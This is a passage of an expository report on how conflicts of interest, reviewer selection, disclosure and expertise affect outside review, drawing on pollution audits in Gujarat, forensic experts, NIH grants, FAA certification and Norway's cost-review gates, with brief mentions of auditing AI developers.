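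Nine audit firms worked under both systems at once in the first year, and fifteen did in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading met the limit when it worked under the new terms, so the improvement did not come from the new terms attracting more honest firms. A firm could employ several teams, so the comparison doesn't quite prove that the same individuals changed their behaviour. The estimate is also less certain (p = 0.12) when the researchers compare each firm's readings with the backchecks, because they had far fewer such pairs.

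This comparison also comes close to a proper test for a drop in bias, which must look at work that the reviewers did not expect anyone to examine. Firms that reported fairly honestly where a backcheck was likely kept reporting falsely at other plants in the same season. There is tentative evidence that firms that had recently had a backcheck also became more accurate at the plants under the old terms, perhaps because they began to suspect that the colleges might check those plants too. The auditors seem to have responded to the terms of each job rather than become more honest in general.

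Plants under the new terms also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. A few extremely dirty plants under the old terms account for part of the difference, which falls to 0.11 if the top 1% of readings are capped. Duflo and colleagues think the extreme readings were genuine, since those plants had a history of violations. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, because nearly all of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

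The Board's enforcement habits probably explain this pattern. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in more than 70% of cases where its inspectors found pollution at over ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases where pollution exceeded the limit by less than half. An honest report therefore put mainly very dirty plants at risk of these penalties. If the Board had ignored the reports, as it largely had before, better auditing might not have reduced pollution.

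### Why the parts work together

The experiment tested the four changes as a package because there were too few plants to test each one separately. The results therefore don't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment and how much from the backchecks. Duflo and colleagues argue that some of the changes would have done little alone. If the plant can still choose its auditor, a reputation for leniency remains valuable even with backchecks. If the regulator assigns the auditor but the fee is too low to cover the laboratory work, the auditor still has a reason to invent the readings. An auditor who earns more but never faces a check can simply keep the extra money. The researchers cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires in which higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high.

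One clue suggests that accuracy pay had an effect of its own. Pollution reported by auditors under the new terms had been falling through 2009 but jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of 2010, when the bonuses began. As far as the researchers could tell, the plants had not suddenly become dirtier, so the auditors had probably become more truthful. This evidence is weaker than the main result because the bonuses began at the same time for every auditor under the new terms.

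Some arithmetic, which is not from the Gujarat paper, helps show what each part does. Suppose a reviewer gains B by pleasing the client and loses L if caught, which happens with probability p. A reviewer who cares only about money is better off telling the truth when pL > B. At p = 0.2, the rate of backchecks in Gujarat, L must be more than five times B. If pleasing the client would bring in $10,000 of future fees, the reviewer must stand to lose more than $50,000.

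A regulator could meet this condition by checking more often or punishing more heavily, but small audit firms may have little to lose beyond their licence. The regulator can also reduce B by assigning reviewers itself. If the client can't hire or dismiss the reviewer, a lenient report earns the reviewer no future fees, only whatever the client is willing to pay in secret. If that payment is $1,000, the same 20% check rate is enough with a penalty of just over $5,000.

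The value of p also depends on how easily a check can expose a slanted report. Two measurements of sulphur dioxide at the same chimney should roughly agree, so a second measurement can expose a false one. But experts may honestly disagree about whether a bridge design is safe, so a reviewer who slanted that judgement could defend it as an honest opinion. If a check would expose the slant only half the time, checking 20% of reports gives p = 0.1, and L must exceed ten times B.

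### Collusion and random checks

Heavier penalties for a client can give it more reason to bribe its reviewer. *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1993) presents a theoretical model in which shareholders use auditors' reports to control a manager who knows more about the business than they do, but the auditor and the manager can collude. The more severely the shareholders would punish the manager, the more the manager will pay for a false report, which makes collusion more expensive to prevent. The best policy therefore stops short of the maximum deterrent, even if there is no legal limit on punishment.

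A polluting plant that faces a $20,000 fine would likewise pay an auditor up to $20,000 to avoid it. If the regulator doubles the fine, the most the plant would pay in a bribe also doubles, and the auditor's expected penalty must double to keep the auditor honest. A regulator that raises fines without strengthening its checks on auditors may get worse information.

Kofman and Lawarree compare internal auditors, who cost nothing to use but may collude with the manager, with external auditors, who are costly but never collude. They found that the best contract may use external audits at random. Using them every time would waste money when the internal report was honest, but never using them would make collusion safe. Random external audits are therefore most attractive when routine ones are too expensive and insiders would otherwise have a strong reason to collude. In their model, auditors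 are also worth having only if they have good information and the manager has a lot to lose.

Gujarat's backchecks followed much the same logic, with the colleges as the expensive second reviewer. In the model, though, external auditors are honest by assumption, and the evidence on resident bank examiners and industry-funded patient groups suggests that real ones may not stay honest. Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that the backcheckers might eventually have begun to collude with the auditors, and their experiment was too short to find out. They tentatively estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, but the cost would be higher if the regulator also had to keep monitoring the backcheckers.

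Defenders of client-paid review can reply, with some justification, that reviewers have reputations to protect. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more even in Gujarat, and they expect reputation to matter more in markets with a few large firms. But they also point out that such firms still failed in the United States when regulators did not watch them closely. They cite a study by Strobl and Xia that compared credit ratings from an agency paid by the companies it rated with ratings from one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

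### Loyalty to the side that hires

Reviewers may come to see a case from the point of view of whoever hired them. The calculation above leaves this out, because it assumes that reviewers know the truth and decide whether to report it. *Adversarial Bias Among Forensic Psychologists* (2013), a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, distinguishes three ways a court can end up with a partisan expert. The expert may be a "hired gun", may unconsciously slant testimony to be a good member of the team, or may sincerely hold an unusual opinion that one side went looking for.

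These explanations are hard to separate using ordinary court records, because lawyers choose their experts. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues, in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, got around this by deceiving the experts they studied. They offered 118 experienced forensic psychologists and psychiatrists a two-day workshop on assessing sexually violent offenders. In return, the experts agreed to do paid consulting for a state agency that was supposedly reviewing many case files, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*. Weeks later the experts came back, met a real attorney, and scored four offenders' risk on two widely used instruments.

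The researchers paid 108 experts to review the same four files. Experts who believed they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who believed they were working for the defence, by as much as 0.85 standard deviations. If scores followed a bell curve, a difference of that size would put the average prosecution expert above about 80% of the defence experts.

The researchers chose which side each expert was told they were working for, so the gap cannot be explained by lawyers choosing experts who already agreed with them. Some of the experts may have been deliberately trying to please the attorney, but many people in the profession try hard to be objective, and one short engagement was enough to produce the effect. Not every expert showed the effect, but UVA Health reports that most pairs of experts on opposing sides differed by more than chance would explain.

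The bias was much larger on the more subjective of the two instruments, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime*. One would expect this if the experts were resolving doubts in favour of their own side. The reports that are hardest to check are therefore probably the most exposed to this kind of bias.

A central fund may not solve the problem, because an expert appointed by a regulator could become loyal to the regulator and judge a company too harshly, just as the experts who believed they were working for the prosecution gave higher scores. Hiding who commissioned the review would help, but this is rarely possible when the reviewer has to visit a company and interview its staff. It is more practical for the regulator to ask for specific measurements wherever it can and to keep its view of the company out of the instructions.

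### Who pays when someone else chooses

Global clothing and electronics brands hire auditors to inspect working conditions at the factories that supply them. These audits can fail badly. In 2012 auditors certified a factory in Pakistan a few weeks before a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped by locked emergency exits and barred windows.

Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, mention this case and analyse 16,795 audits that one large auditing company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. The audits recorded 6.5 violations on average. The researchers compared audits of the same factory with each other, so lasting differences between factories could not distort the results. They also allowed for the number of earlier audits, since a factory may fix problems between visits.

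| Feature of the audit | Difference in violations recorded per audit |
|---|---|
| The supplier or its agent paid, instead of the brand | 0.6 fewer |
| A team member had audited the factory before | 0.3 fewer |
| The best-trained team member had taken one more auditing course | 0.14 more |
| A team member had a graduate degree | No significant difference |
| The team was all female, instead of all male | 0.35 more |
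| The visit was unannounced | 0.2 more, not statistically significant |

Audits that the supplier or its agent paid for recorded about 8% fewer violations. This seems small next to the Gujarat result, but the two are not directly comparable. The Gujarat figure is the reduction in false reports, measured by backchecks, whereas Short and colleagues had only the auditors' own counts and could not tell how many violations went unrecorded.

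The difference may also have arisen because a factory that paid for its audit could not usually shop around for a lenient auditor, while plants under Gujarat's old system could. The brands nearly always decided which factories would be audited and who would pay. If that is the explanation, the power to choose the reviewer does more damage than the payment, and a company could safely pay for a review as long as someone else picked the reviewer. The studies don't prove this, because an international auditing company also has more of a reputation to lose than a small firm in Surat. But they do suggest that control over appointments is more important than a central pool, which also appears in proposals for auditing AI companies.

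Returning auditors recorded 4% fewer violations. Short and colleagues suggest that these auditors may have grown friendly with the managers or kept looking for the problems they had found last time. The researchers recommend regular rotation, but the effect is modest, and Gujarat's three-year limit had not stopped false reporting. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year for financial auditors, who first have to learn a company's books.

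Training in auditing was more useful than general education. The courses covered skills such as interpreting national labour law and spotting a manipulated payroll. A team whose best-trained member had taken nine courses would record about one more violation than one whose best-trained member had taken two. More experienced auditors also recorded more violations, though each extra year added less. Managers at auditing companies told Short and colleagues that availability and language skills largely determined who went to which factory. Brands could influence the choice of team, but very few tried.

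### Disclosing the conflict

Where a conflict of interest remains, the usual remedy is to require the adviser to disclose it, so that the recipient can allow for it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested this with students who guessed the value of coins in a jar. The guessers saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away. Advisers could examine it closely, knew it held between $10 and $30, and gave the guesser a written suggestion. Guessers earned more for accuracy, but some advisers earned more if the guess was too high.

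These advisers also recorded private estimates and were paid according to how accurate those were. When the guessers did not know about the conflict of interest, the advisers' suggestions exceeded their private estimates by $3.32 on average. When the guessers read a note in bold type about how the adviser was paid, the exaggeration rose to $7.10. Guessers moved further from the advice after reading the note, but by less than $2.50, while the advice rose by $4. Their average error increased from $5.14 to $6.69.

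Cain, Loewenstein and Moore give two possible reasons for the advisers' behaviour, which they examined further in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011). An adviser who expects the listener to discount the advice may exaggerate to compensate. Disclosure may also give the adviser a moral licence to offer biased advice, because misleading someone who has been warned can seem more acceptable.

One weakness of the coin experiment is that people tended to underestimate the value of the jars, so an inflated suggestion could be closer to the truth. Cain's dissertation, which has the same title as the 2005 article, describes a second experiment that avoids this problem by using the sale prices of real houses in Pittsburgh. On average, advisers without a conflict suggested about $204,000, those with an undisclosed conflict about $236,000, and those who had to write out a disclosure by hand about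 $255,000.

Sunita Sah, who studies conflicts of interest, repeated the house-price experiment and also found that disclosure made advisers more biased. In her experiment alone, she found little or no effect on the people receiving the advice, but in the combined results of both experiments, disclosure left them financially worse off. The evidence that disclosure makes advisers more biased is therefore stronger than the evidence that it harms the people they advise.

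Other experiments found that disclosure reduced bias, for example when listeners could punish bad advice or when advisers had a reputation to build. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) argues that those experiments made lying unrealistically easy to detect. In several of them, the advisers knew a narrow range containing the true value, so any suggestion outside it was plainly false. By contrast, a doctor who prescribes a sponsor's drug can usually believe, or at least plausibly say, that it was the best choice. On this reading, the two sets of results are compatible. Disclosure can help when a listener can later find out whether the advice was honest, as the backchecks in Gujarat made possible, but it can backfire when nobody can find out.

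When the party under review pays the reviewer, competition among reviewers can reward leniency, as it did in Gujarat's cut-price audits. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, ran another coin-jar experiment and concluded that mandatory disclosure can make matters worse and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. But the clients in their experiment wanted accurate advice, which a party under review may not.

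Disclosure can make people more likely to follow advice that they distrust. *The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023) describes an experiment in which people chose between two lotteries, one worth more than twice as much as the other on average. When an adviser with a hidden interest recommended the worse lottery, 52% took it, compared with 81% when the adviser disclosed the interest, although disclosure made people trust the advice less. Many felt uncomfortable about depriving the adviser of a reward.

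Two changes removed much of this pressure. In one experiment, compliance was 84% when the adviser disclosed the conflict in person but 52% when a third party disclosed it. In another, compliance dropped from 88% to 50% when people could reconsider after the adviser had left. A government that relies on a conflicted reviewer could therefore publish the reviewer's ties itself and have officials decide without the reviewer in the room.

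Expert readers may also fail to allow for disclosed conflicts of interest. Lab Manager's *Study* describes an experiment in which disclosed conflicts did not change most scientific peer reviewers' assessments.

In the most hopeful result, reported in Medical Xpress' *Nothing to declare* (2014), advisers who could avoid a conflict of interest did so when they expected to have to disclose it. A doctor, for example, may refuse a drug company's free pens to avoid the embarrassment of declaring them. An auditor paid by the client can't avoid the conflict, because the audit fee itself creates it.

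## What outsiders know and what they miss

The engineering-college staff who repeated the auditors' readings in Gujarat had no stake in the plants and knew how to measure chimney gas. Few outside reviewers are both that independent and that competent. An official who insists on a reviewer without ties to the field may have to accept one who knows less about it.

### Doing the work and talking about it

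The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguished two kinds of expertise in *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002). Someone with contributory expertise can do the work of a field, such as designing an aircraft engine. Someone with interactional expertise knows the field's language and reasoning well enough to question its practitioners, but cannot do their work. The standard example is Collins himself, who spent years studying the physicists who search for gravitational waves. According to a book review in *American Scientist*, he can discuss their subject in a way that passes for expertise, although he cannot perform the experiments or do the mathematics.

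A reviewer with contributory expertise can rerun a calculation, repeat a measurement, or notice that the engineers skipped a step any practitioner would have taken. A reviewer with only interactional expertise cannot do these things, but can ask why the engineers rejected another design, judge whether the answer makes sense, and find out whether other specialists would accept it. In *Watching the Watchmaker*, a study of aircraft regulation, Downer (2009) emphasises two uses of interactional expertise: translating between groups and judging which claims deserve more trust. The second use matters more to an official who has two contradictory reports.

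People acquire interactional expertise through long contact with practitioners, which is a drawback for outside review. A reviewer who wants to understand bankers has to spend time with them, and that may be how some of the Dutch supervisors came to say "we" when talking about banks. The reviewer may also pick up practitioners' shared mistakes, which a contributory expert from an adjacent discipline may be more likely to notice.

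### Better informed and more biased

The clearest measurement of the trade-off between knowledge and independence comes from a study of grant review at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research. Committees of active scientists score grant applications from other scientists. The economist Danielle Li linked almost 100,000 applications to the committees that judged them. The details here come from an early version of her study, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2013).

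Li counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. She measured an application's quality by the articles later published from the research it described and the citations they received. She could do this even for rejected applications, because many applicants had nearly finished the research before they applied and published it anyway. She included only articles published too soon for the grant to have affected them.

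Good scientists get more citations, so applicants whom reviewers had cited might simply have been better. Li therefore compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent members. Permanent members serve four-year terms and have more influence on the committee than temporary members with similar qualifications.

Each additional permanent committee member who was close to an applicant raised the applicant's chance of funding by 3.1%, as much as a quarter of a standard deviation improvement in quality did. But the committees were also better at identifying good research from these applicants. The correlation Li used to measure this was over 50% higher for applicants close to at least one permanent member. Treating these applicants as if they were not close to anyone influential would have removed both the bias and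 the information, and the quality of the funded research would have fallen by 2–3%.

In the published version, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), Li is slightly more cautious and says that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harms of bias. On these figures, excluding close reviewers would do a little harm on average. That might be acceptable if it had some other benefit, such as making the field more open to newcomers, a concern Li mentioned in the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017).

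In Li's model, biased advice can still be worth having. Let *Q* be the quality of an application and *U* the value of the best alternative use of the money. An impartial reviewer recommends the grant if *Q* seems greater than *U*. A reviewer who gets a private benefit *B* from seeing related work funded recommends it if *Q* seems greater than *U* − *B*. If *U* is 10 and *B* is 2, this reviewer recommends anything that seems better than 8. The committee knows this, but it still gains from following the advice as long as the recommended applications are worth more than 10 on average. If *B* is so large that their average falls below 10, the committee does best to ignore the reviewer, and the reviewer's knowledge goes unused.

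Li's study is a limited guide to outside review because the more distant reviewers were also biomedical scientists on the same specialist committees, so Li compared closer insiders with more distant ones. The study also judged research by its citations, which come mostly from within the field. If a whole field overrates one line of research, its members will both fund it and cite it, and their shared mistake would look like good judgement by Li's measure. The study therefore provides little evidence about professional capture, in which the field's own standard needs checking.

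Reviewers do not always favour proposals close to their own expertise. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) ran a grant competition as an experiment, hiding the applicants' identities, and found that reviewers were harsher on such proposals. Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson (2016), in *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, suggest that experts and other reviewers may notice different strengths and weaknesses. Reviewers at the NIH knew who had applied, so some of the favouritism Li found may have been towards people rather than topics. If so, hiding names would reduce the bias without losing the reviewers' knowledge, although this is hardly possible when the applicant is a large company with a well-known product.

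### Surgeons and their operations

Medicine offers a more direct test of whether practitioners overrate their own practices. Health researchers often ask panels of doctors to rate how appropriate a procedure is for many kinds of patient, usually on a nine-point scale. Some panellists perform the procedure and others do not, but all rate the same cases.

*Effect of Panel Composition on Physician Ratings of Appropriateness* (Herrin, Etchason and colleagues, 1997) re-examined a nine-member panel on surgery for abdominal aortic aneurysm, a dangerous swelling of the body's main artery. Three members were vascular surgeons, who perform the operation. Across 782 indications, the surgeons rated the appropriateness of surgery at 5.1 on average, compared with 4.5 for the other six doctors. The gap was wider on whether surgery was necessary, with averages of 6.8 for the surgeons and 5.8 for the others.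 The surgeons also agreed more than the other doctors did with the guidelines of the surgeons' professional societies, which helps explain why those guidelines differed from the whole panel's verdict.

Three surgeons are a small sample, but other studies found the same tendency. On panels that rated treatments for blocked heart arteries, heart surgeons gave balloon angioplasty, which cardiologists perform, ratings 0.64 to 1.22 points lower than the cardiologists did. They rated bypass surgery, their own operation, 0.59 to 0.69 points higher. *A systematic review of factors affecting the judgments produced by formal consensus* (Hutchings and Raine, 2006) examined 22 studies of differences within panels and 30 of differences between them. It concluded that practitioners who perform a procedure tend to stress its appropriateness more than others do. It also found that people subject to performance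 criteria are more critical of them than others are. A government should remember this when it asks an industry to comment on the standards for auditing that industry.

Ayanian, Landrum and Normand (1998) provide some evidence that practitioners rate their own procedures higher for reasons other than knowing more about them. They asked 1,058 US doctors how appropriate coronary angiography, an examination of the heart's arteries, is after a heart attack. For patients without complications, cardiologists who performed invasive procedures rated it more appropriate than cardiologists who did not. Both groups had trained in the same specialty, so general knowledge of the heart is unlikely to explain the gap. However, doctors who already believe in a procedure may be more likely to learn it.

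The non-performers may have biases of their own. Doctors employed by health maintenance organisations rated angiography lower than other doctors did. These organisations provide care for a fixed payment, so they bear the cost of each extra test. An official therefore cannot tell whether performers or non-performers are right from the difference between their ratings.

To find out, researchers need an independent standard such as a clinical trial. Shekelle, Chassin and Park (1998), in *Assessing the Predictive Validity of the RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method Criteria*, compared a panel's ratings of an operation to clear the arteries in the neck with the results of later randomised trials. The trials confirmed the ratings for 44 indications, which covered almost 30% of the operations performed in 1981, and refuted none. This is reassuring about panels, but it does not show what each member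 contributed.

In one experiment, sixteen panels rated psychological therapies and antidepressants for irritable bowel syndrome, chronic fatigue syndrome and chronic back pain. Some panels consisted only of general practitioners, while others also included specialists. The panels agreed with the research evidence in only 51% of 192 scenarios. Agreement was more likely when specialists were absent and when the organisers provided a review of the literature. It was also more likely when the evidence matched what clinicians already believed, so the general practitioners had prejudices too.

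Hutchings and Raine prefer panels with several specialties because such panels can take account of a wider range of opinions. Herrin and colleagues warn that a mixed panel's average can hide marked disagreement between its members. An official who receives only a summary rating of 5 cannot tell whether all the members were unsure, or whether the surgeons were enthusiastic and the rest were sceptical. Reporting each group's ratings separately would show which was the case.

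### Judging the engineers instead of the aircraft

Clinical trials can eventually show whether an operation helps, but testing whether a new airliner is safe enough is much harder because serious failures should be extremely rare. Downer argues that regulators of such technologies end up judging the people who build the machine because they cannot judge the machine itself.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, must approve every new aircraft design. One requirement is that an engine survive birds fired into it from a cannon at 200 knots, roughly the speed of an airliner at take-off. Critics, including the pilots' union, say that aircraft often hit birds at higher speeds. The FAA replies that 200 knots puts more stress on the fan blades. Settling this dispute about a single test of a single component would require materials scientists, statisticians, ornithologists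 and others to agree on how to interpret limited evidence.

Downer's explanation is that much engineering knowledge is tacit, meaning that engineers learn it through practice and cannot fully write it down. FAA staff do not build aircraft, so they lack this knowledge. The agency therefore appoints experienced engineers at the manufacturers to check designs and tests on its behalf. The manufacturers nominate most of these "designees" and pay them. In two main branches of the FAA, the number of designees per certification staff member rose from about 3 in 1980 to 11 in 1992. In 1993 congressional auditors concluded that designees were doing 90–95% of all regulatory activities. Delegation was greatest for the most innovative systems.

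The FAA keeps a role by watching the designees. Its staff talk to engineers constantly and learn who is careful, who is honest and whose doubts to take seriously. Downer calls this "second-order" regulation and sees it as a use of interactional expertise, because the staff can tell which wing designers other engineers respect even though they could not design a wing themselves. A British defence regulator whom Downer quotes described the same method in an interview, saying that one organisation could contain both groups fit for safety-critical work and groups that the regulator would not trust to program a fruit machine.

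This looks like a clear conflict of interest. Official inquiries have mostly dismissed the worry, on the grounds that manufacturers lose money when their aircraft crash. After a series of accidents in the 1970s and 1980s, for example, airlines cancelled options to buy the DC-10, and its maker eventually had to merge with Boeing. Downer finds the argument credible but incomplete. If self-interest were enough to keep aircraft safe, certification would be unnecessary. A manufacturer may also stake the whole company on a new model, which puts pressure on its engineers to get it approved.

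Later events strengthened the objection by showing that a regulator that relies on people it trusts is badly exposed when they keep quiet. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down. A US House committee reported in 2020 that Boeing had withheld crucial information about the software from the FAA. It also found that some Boeing employees authorised to act for the agency had known of safety concerns and failed to pass them on.

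The FAA's dependence on manufacturers was partly a choice, although Downer treats it as unavoidable and quotes a former engineer who was appalled by the idea of a government body as large as the industry it checks. The agency had identified 23 fields in which it needed its own specialists, but by 1998 it had filled only eight posts. A few dozen specialists, though too few to certify an airliner, could have examined designees' reasoning on the newest systems, where the agency relied on them most.

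The method may also not work outside aviation. In a later paper, Downer argues that engineers manage the reliability of airliners in ways highly specific to that field, and that calculations that have proved accurate for aircraft deserve less trust for nuclear reactors. Even in aviation, judging engineers by their reputation among other engineers leaves the profession's assumptions unexamined. The FAA considers an aircraft safe if it does not crash. Campaigners who want smoke hoods and backward-facing seats point out that about 80% of US airline accidents are survivable. Downer says the agency cannot argue convincingly for such measures without departing from its own definition of safety. This can happen even when every designee is honest, because a profession with what Abbott called jurisdiction also defines the problem.

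### Knowledge without credentials

The people who could correct the experts sometimes do not look like experts themselves. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident in April 1986, rain washed radioactive caesium onto the hills of Cumbria, in north-west England. In June the British government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep there, and its scientists expected the problem to pass within about three weeks. But restrictions on some farms lasted until 2012. The scientists had assumed that the caesium would behave as it does in clay soils, which bind it. In the acid, peaty soils of the hills, the grass continued to take up caesium and the sheep continued to eat it.

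Brian Wynne, a British sociologist, interviewed the farmers and described the episode in *Misunderstood Misunderstanding* (1992). In one experiment, officials spread a caesium-absorbing mineral on plots of land and fenced sheep in to graze them. The farmers warned that hill sheep do not thrive in enclosures and that the results would be useless. The scientists ignored them, and later abandoned the experiment for much the same reason the farmers had given.

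Collins and Evans re-examined the case and concluded that the farmers were not lay people in the relevant sense. They had contributory expertise in hill farming but no certificates. The farmers and officials could have worked together without learning each other's trade, but someone had to be able to talk to both sides, and the officials made little effort to do so. The farmers would probably not have found the error about soil chemistry, which needed a soil scientist. But they could have told the officials how sheep behave, which was enough to show that the experiment would fail.

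According to Downer, other scholars, including Wynne and Sheila Jasanoff, objected to this framework. Jasanoff argued that the central question in most technical disputes over policy is what counts as relevant knowledge. If officials recognise only established specialists, they may leave out people who know something crucial. However, Collins and Evans do not think that everyone affected is an expert, and their theory sometimes supports less public involvement.

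Unlike the farmers, the public members of US occupational licensing boards usually have no special knowledge of the trade. They also have few votes. In *Foxes at the Henhouse* (2017), the legal scholar Rebecca Haw Allensworth found that state law required practitioners to hold a majority on about 85% of boards. North Carolina's dental board, for example, had six dentists, a hygienist and one consumer. It sent at least 47 letters telling non-dentists to stop offering teeth whitening, although most of the complaints it had received were about their low prices and few were about harm to customers. In 2015 the US Supreme Court ruled that the board was not immune from antitrust law, because practising dentists controlled it and the state did not actively supervise it.

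A single consumer member could not have outvoted the dentists, so the case is little evidence of what lay members could achieve with more power. There is little research on whether lay members change boards' decisions. Asking for evidence that teeth whitening had hurt anyone takes little technical knowledge, but the dental board needed someone who could ask and enough votes to insist on an answer.

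### When a second opinion helps

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows when a less knowledgeable outsider improves the advice. Suppose an official wants to know what a tunnel will cost, and measures errors in billions of dollars. Estimators are usually scored by mean squared error, which is the average of the squared errors. It equals the square of the bias plus the variance, where bias is the average error in one direction and variance is a measure of how widely the estimates scatter.

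The insider's estimates are too low by 0.5 on average and have a variance of 0.25, so their mean squared error is 0.5² + 0.25 = 0.50. The outsider knows less but has no bias, so the mean squared error of the outsider's estimates equals their variance, 0.64. An official who had to choose one of them should choose the insider.

The official can do better by averaging the two estimates. The average has half the insider's bias, 0.25, which adds 0.0625 to the squared error. If the two people's random errors are independent, the variance of the average is (0.25 + 0.64)/4 = 0.2225. The total is 0.285, little more than half the insider's error. The outsider's variance could rise to 1.5, six times the insider's, before the average was no better than the insider's estimate alone. This supports the view that even a reviewer who is often wrong can be useful.

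Now suppose that the outsider trained with the insiders, uses their data and shares their optimism. Both estimates are too low by 0.5, and their random errors have standard deviations of 0.5 for the insider and 0.8 for the outsider, with a correlation of 0.7. Averaging leaves the bias unchanged, which contributes 0.25 to the expected squared error. The variance of the average contributes (0.25 + 0.64 + 2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.8)/4 = 0.3625. The total is 0.61, compared with 0.50 for the insider alone. The official would have paid for a second opinion that made the advice less accurate, and would trust the advice more because two people agreed.

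| The outsider | Error of the average |
|---|---|
| No bias, independent errors | 0.285 |
| No bias, correlated errors | 0.425 |
| Insider's bias, independent errors | 0.473 |
| Insider's bias, correlated errors | 0.613 |
| *Insider alone, for comparison* | *0.500* |

In this example, sharing the insider's bias does more damage than sharing the random errors, but the outsider makes the official's estimate worse only by sharing both. The numbers would differ in practice, and officials rarely know them in advance. Besides supplying a number to average, reviewers can find specific mistakes. A reviewer who finds an item missing from the tunnel budget can show it to the official, who then doesn't need to know how reliable the reviewer is in general.

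Both the choice of reviewer and the way the review is run affect how much the reviewer's errors overlap with the insider's. Few people have the skills to audit AI developers and no ties to the companies, so an official may have to accept a reviewer who shares some of the insider's background. The official can still ask the reviewer to write down an estimate before seeing the insider's, and to use data from another source. Finding another source is often harder, because the party under review may hold the only data.

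## External review of roads, waterways and other public works

Once a road or railway is in use, anyone can compare its final cost and traffic with what its promoters forecast. This makes public works a good place to check whether outside reviewers improve on insiders' figures. From the early 2000s, the Danish planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg and his colleagues compared forecasts with results for more than 250 transport projects around the world. They found average cost overruns of 20% to 45%, depending on the type of project, according to Odeck, Welde and Volden (2015), in *The Impact of External Quality Assurance of Costs Estimates on Cost Overruns*. Roads had the smallest overruns and railways the largest, and estimates had not improved over several decades.

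Forecasts of rail passengers were also too high, and on average only about half of the expected passengers turned up. Road traffic forecasts were often wrong by a fifth or more, but in both directions, and on average traffic was slightly higher than forecast. The errors therefore favoured the promoters on costs and rail passengers, but not obviously on road traffic.

### Optimism, strategy or honest error

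Flyvbjerg argued that forecasters who made honest mistakes would overestimate costs about as often as they underestimated them, and would improve with practice. Neither was true, so he concluded that many promoters deliberately understated costs to get their projects approved. He accepted that some were optimistic instead, because people who plan a project tend to overlook its risks even when they have nothing to gain. Odeck and colleagues note that several studies support the charge of dishonesty but that decisive proof has been hard to find.

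Critics reply that the size of an overrun depends on which estimate one starts from. The first estimate for a road without a fixed route is little more than a guess, and adding a tunnel later changes the project being estimated. *How Common Is Cost Overrun and Cost Growth?* lists design changes, added scope and price rises as recurring explanations in reviews of large projects. Welde, Aass and Haaskjold's 2025 report on cost control in early planning, *Kostnadskontroll i prosjekters tidligfase*, cites a study of Norwegian roads that attributed overruns to immature plans, too little money to prepare early estimates, and a culture of forgiving cost increases. This suggests that honest error and weak discipline can exist in the same agency.

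Overruns can also appear when no estimate is biased, as the transport economists Jonas Eliasson and Mogens Fosgerau pointed out in 2013. Suppose two roads would each cost 10 billion kroner, and each estimate is equally likely to be 8 or 12 billion. A government that builds whichever road looks cheaper will choose one estimated at 8 billion three times out of four. The roads it builds will have an average estimate of 9 billion but cost 10 billion each.

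Each cause calls for a different kind of review. Optimistic planners need a second opinion from someone not attached to the project, and promoters who distort the figures should not be able to choose their reviewer. If the problem is missing information, an outsider reading the same drawings may do no better than the engineers, and the money would be better spent on testing the ground. If the problem is how projects are selected, reviewers have to assess all the candidates before the government picks one.

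### Norway's two gates

After costly scandals in the 1980s and 1990s, a Norwegian government working group examined eleven large public projects and found that eight had overrun. Since 2000, outside consultants have checked the cost estimates of most large state projects before parliament votes on funding. The scheme first applied to projects above 500 million kroner. The threshold rose to 750 million in 2011 and is now 1 billion, or 300 million for digital projects, according to the Concept Research Programme's *Background and history*.

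*The State project model* (2025), which sets out the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's current rules, requires a review at two points, or gates. The first gate, which Norway added in 2005, comes before the cabinet decides what to build. The responsible ministry describes the problem, such as a slow fjord crossing, and compares doing nothing with at least two solutions, perhaps a bridge and a better ferry. The reviewers check the reasoning, do their own cost-benefit analysis and recommend how to rank the options.

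The second gate comes once the chosen project has a detailed plan, just before parliament sets its budget. The reviewers examine the cost estimate, the plans for managing the project and at least two ways of contracting out the work, then produce their own estimate. This usually takes two to five months, according to the Concept Research Programme's *The quality assurance scheme*.

Both the agency and the reviewers express uncertainty as probabilities. The final cost has a 50% chance of staying within a figure called P50 and an 85% chance of staying within P85. Parliament normally sets the budget close to P85, minus the value of some cuts the agency could make if necessary. The agency has to aim for P50 and needs its ministry's consent to spend the reserve above it. According to *Kvalitetssikret etter alle statens regler* (Bakke, Knudssøn and Larsen, 2014), by journalists at the public broadcaster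 NRK, most of the ministries in the original working group had opposed this reserve because they feared that agencies would spend whatever parliament approved.

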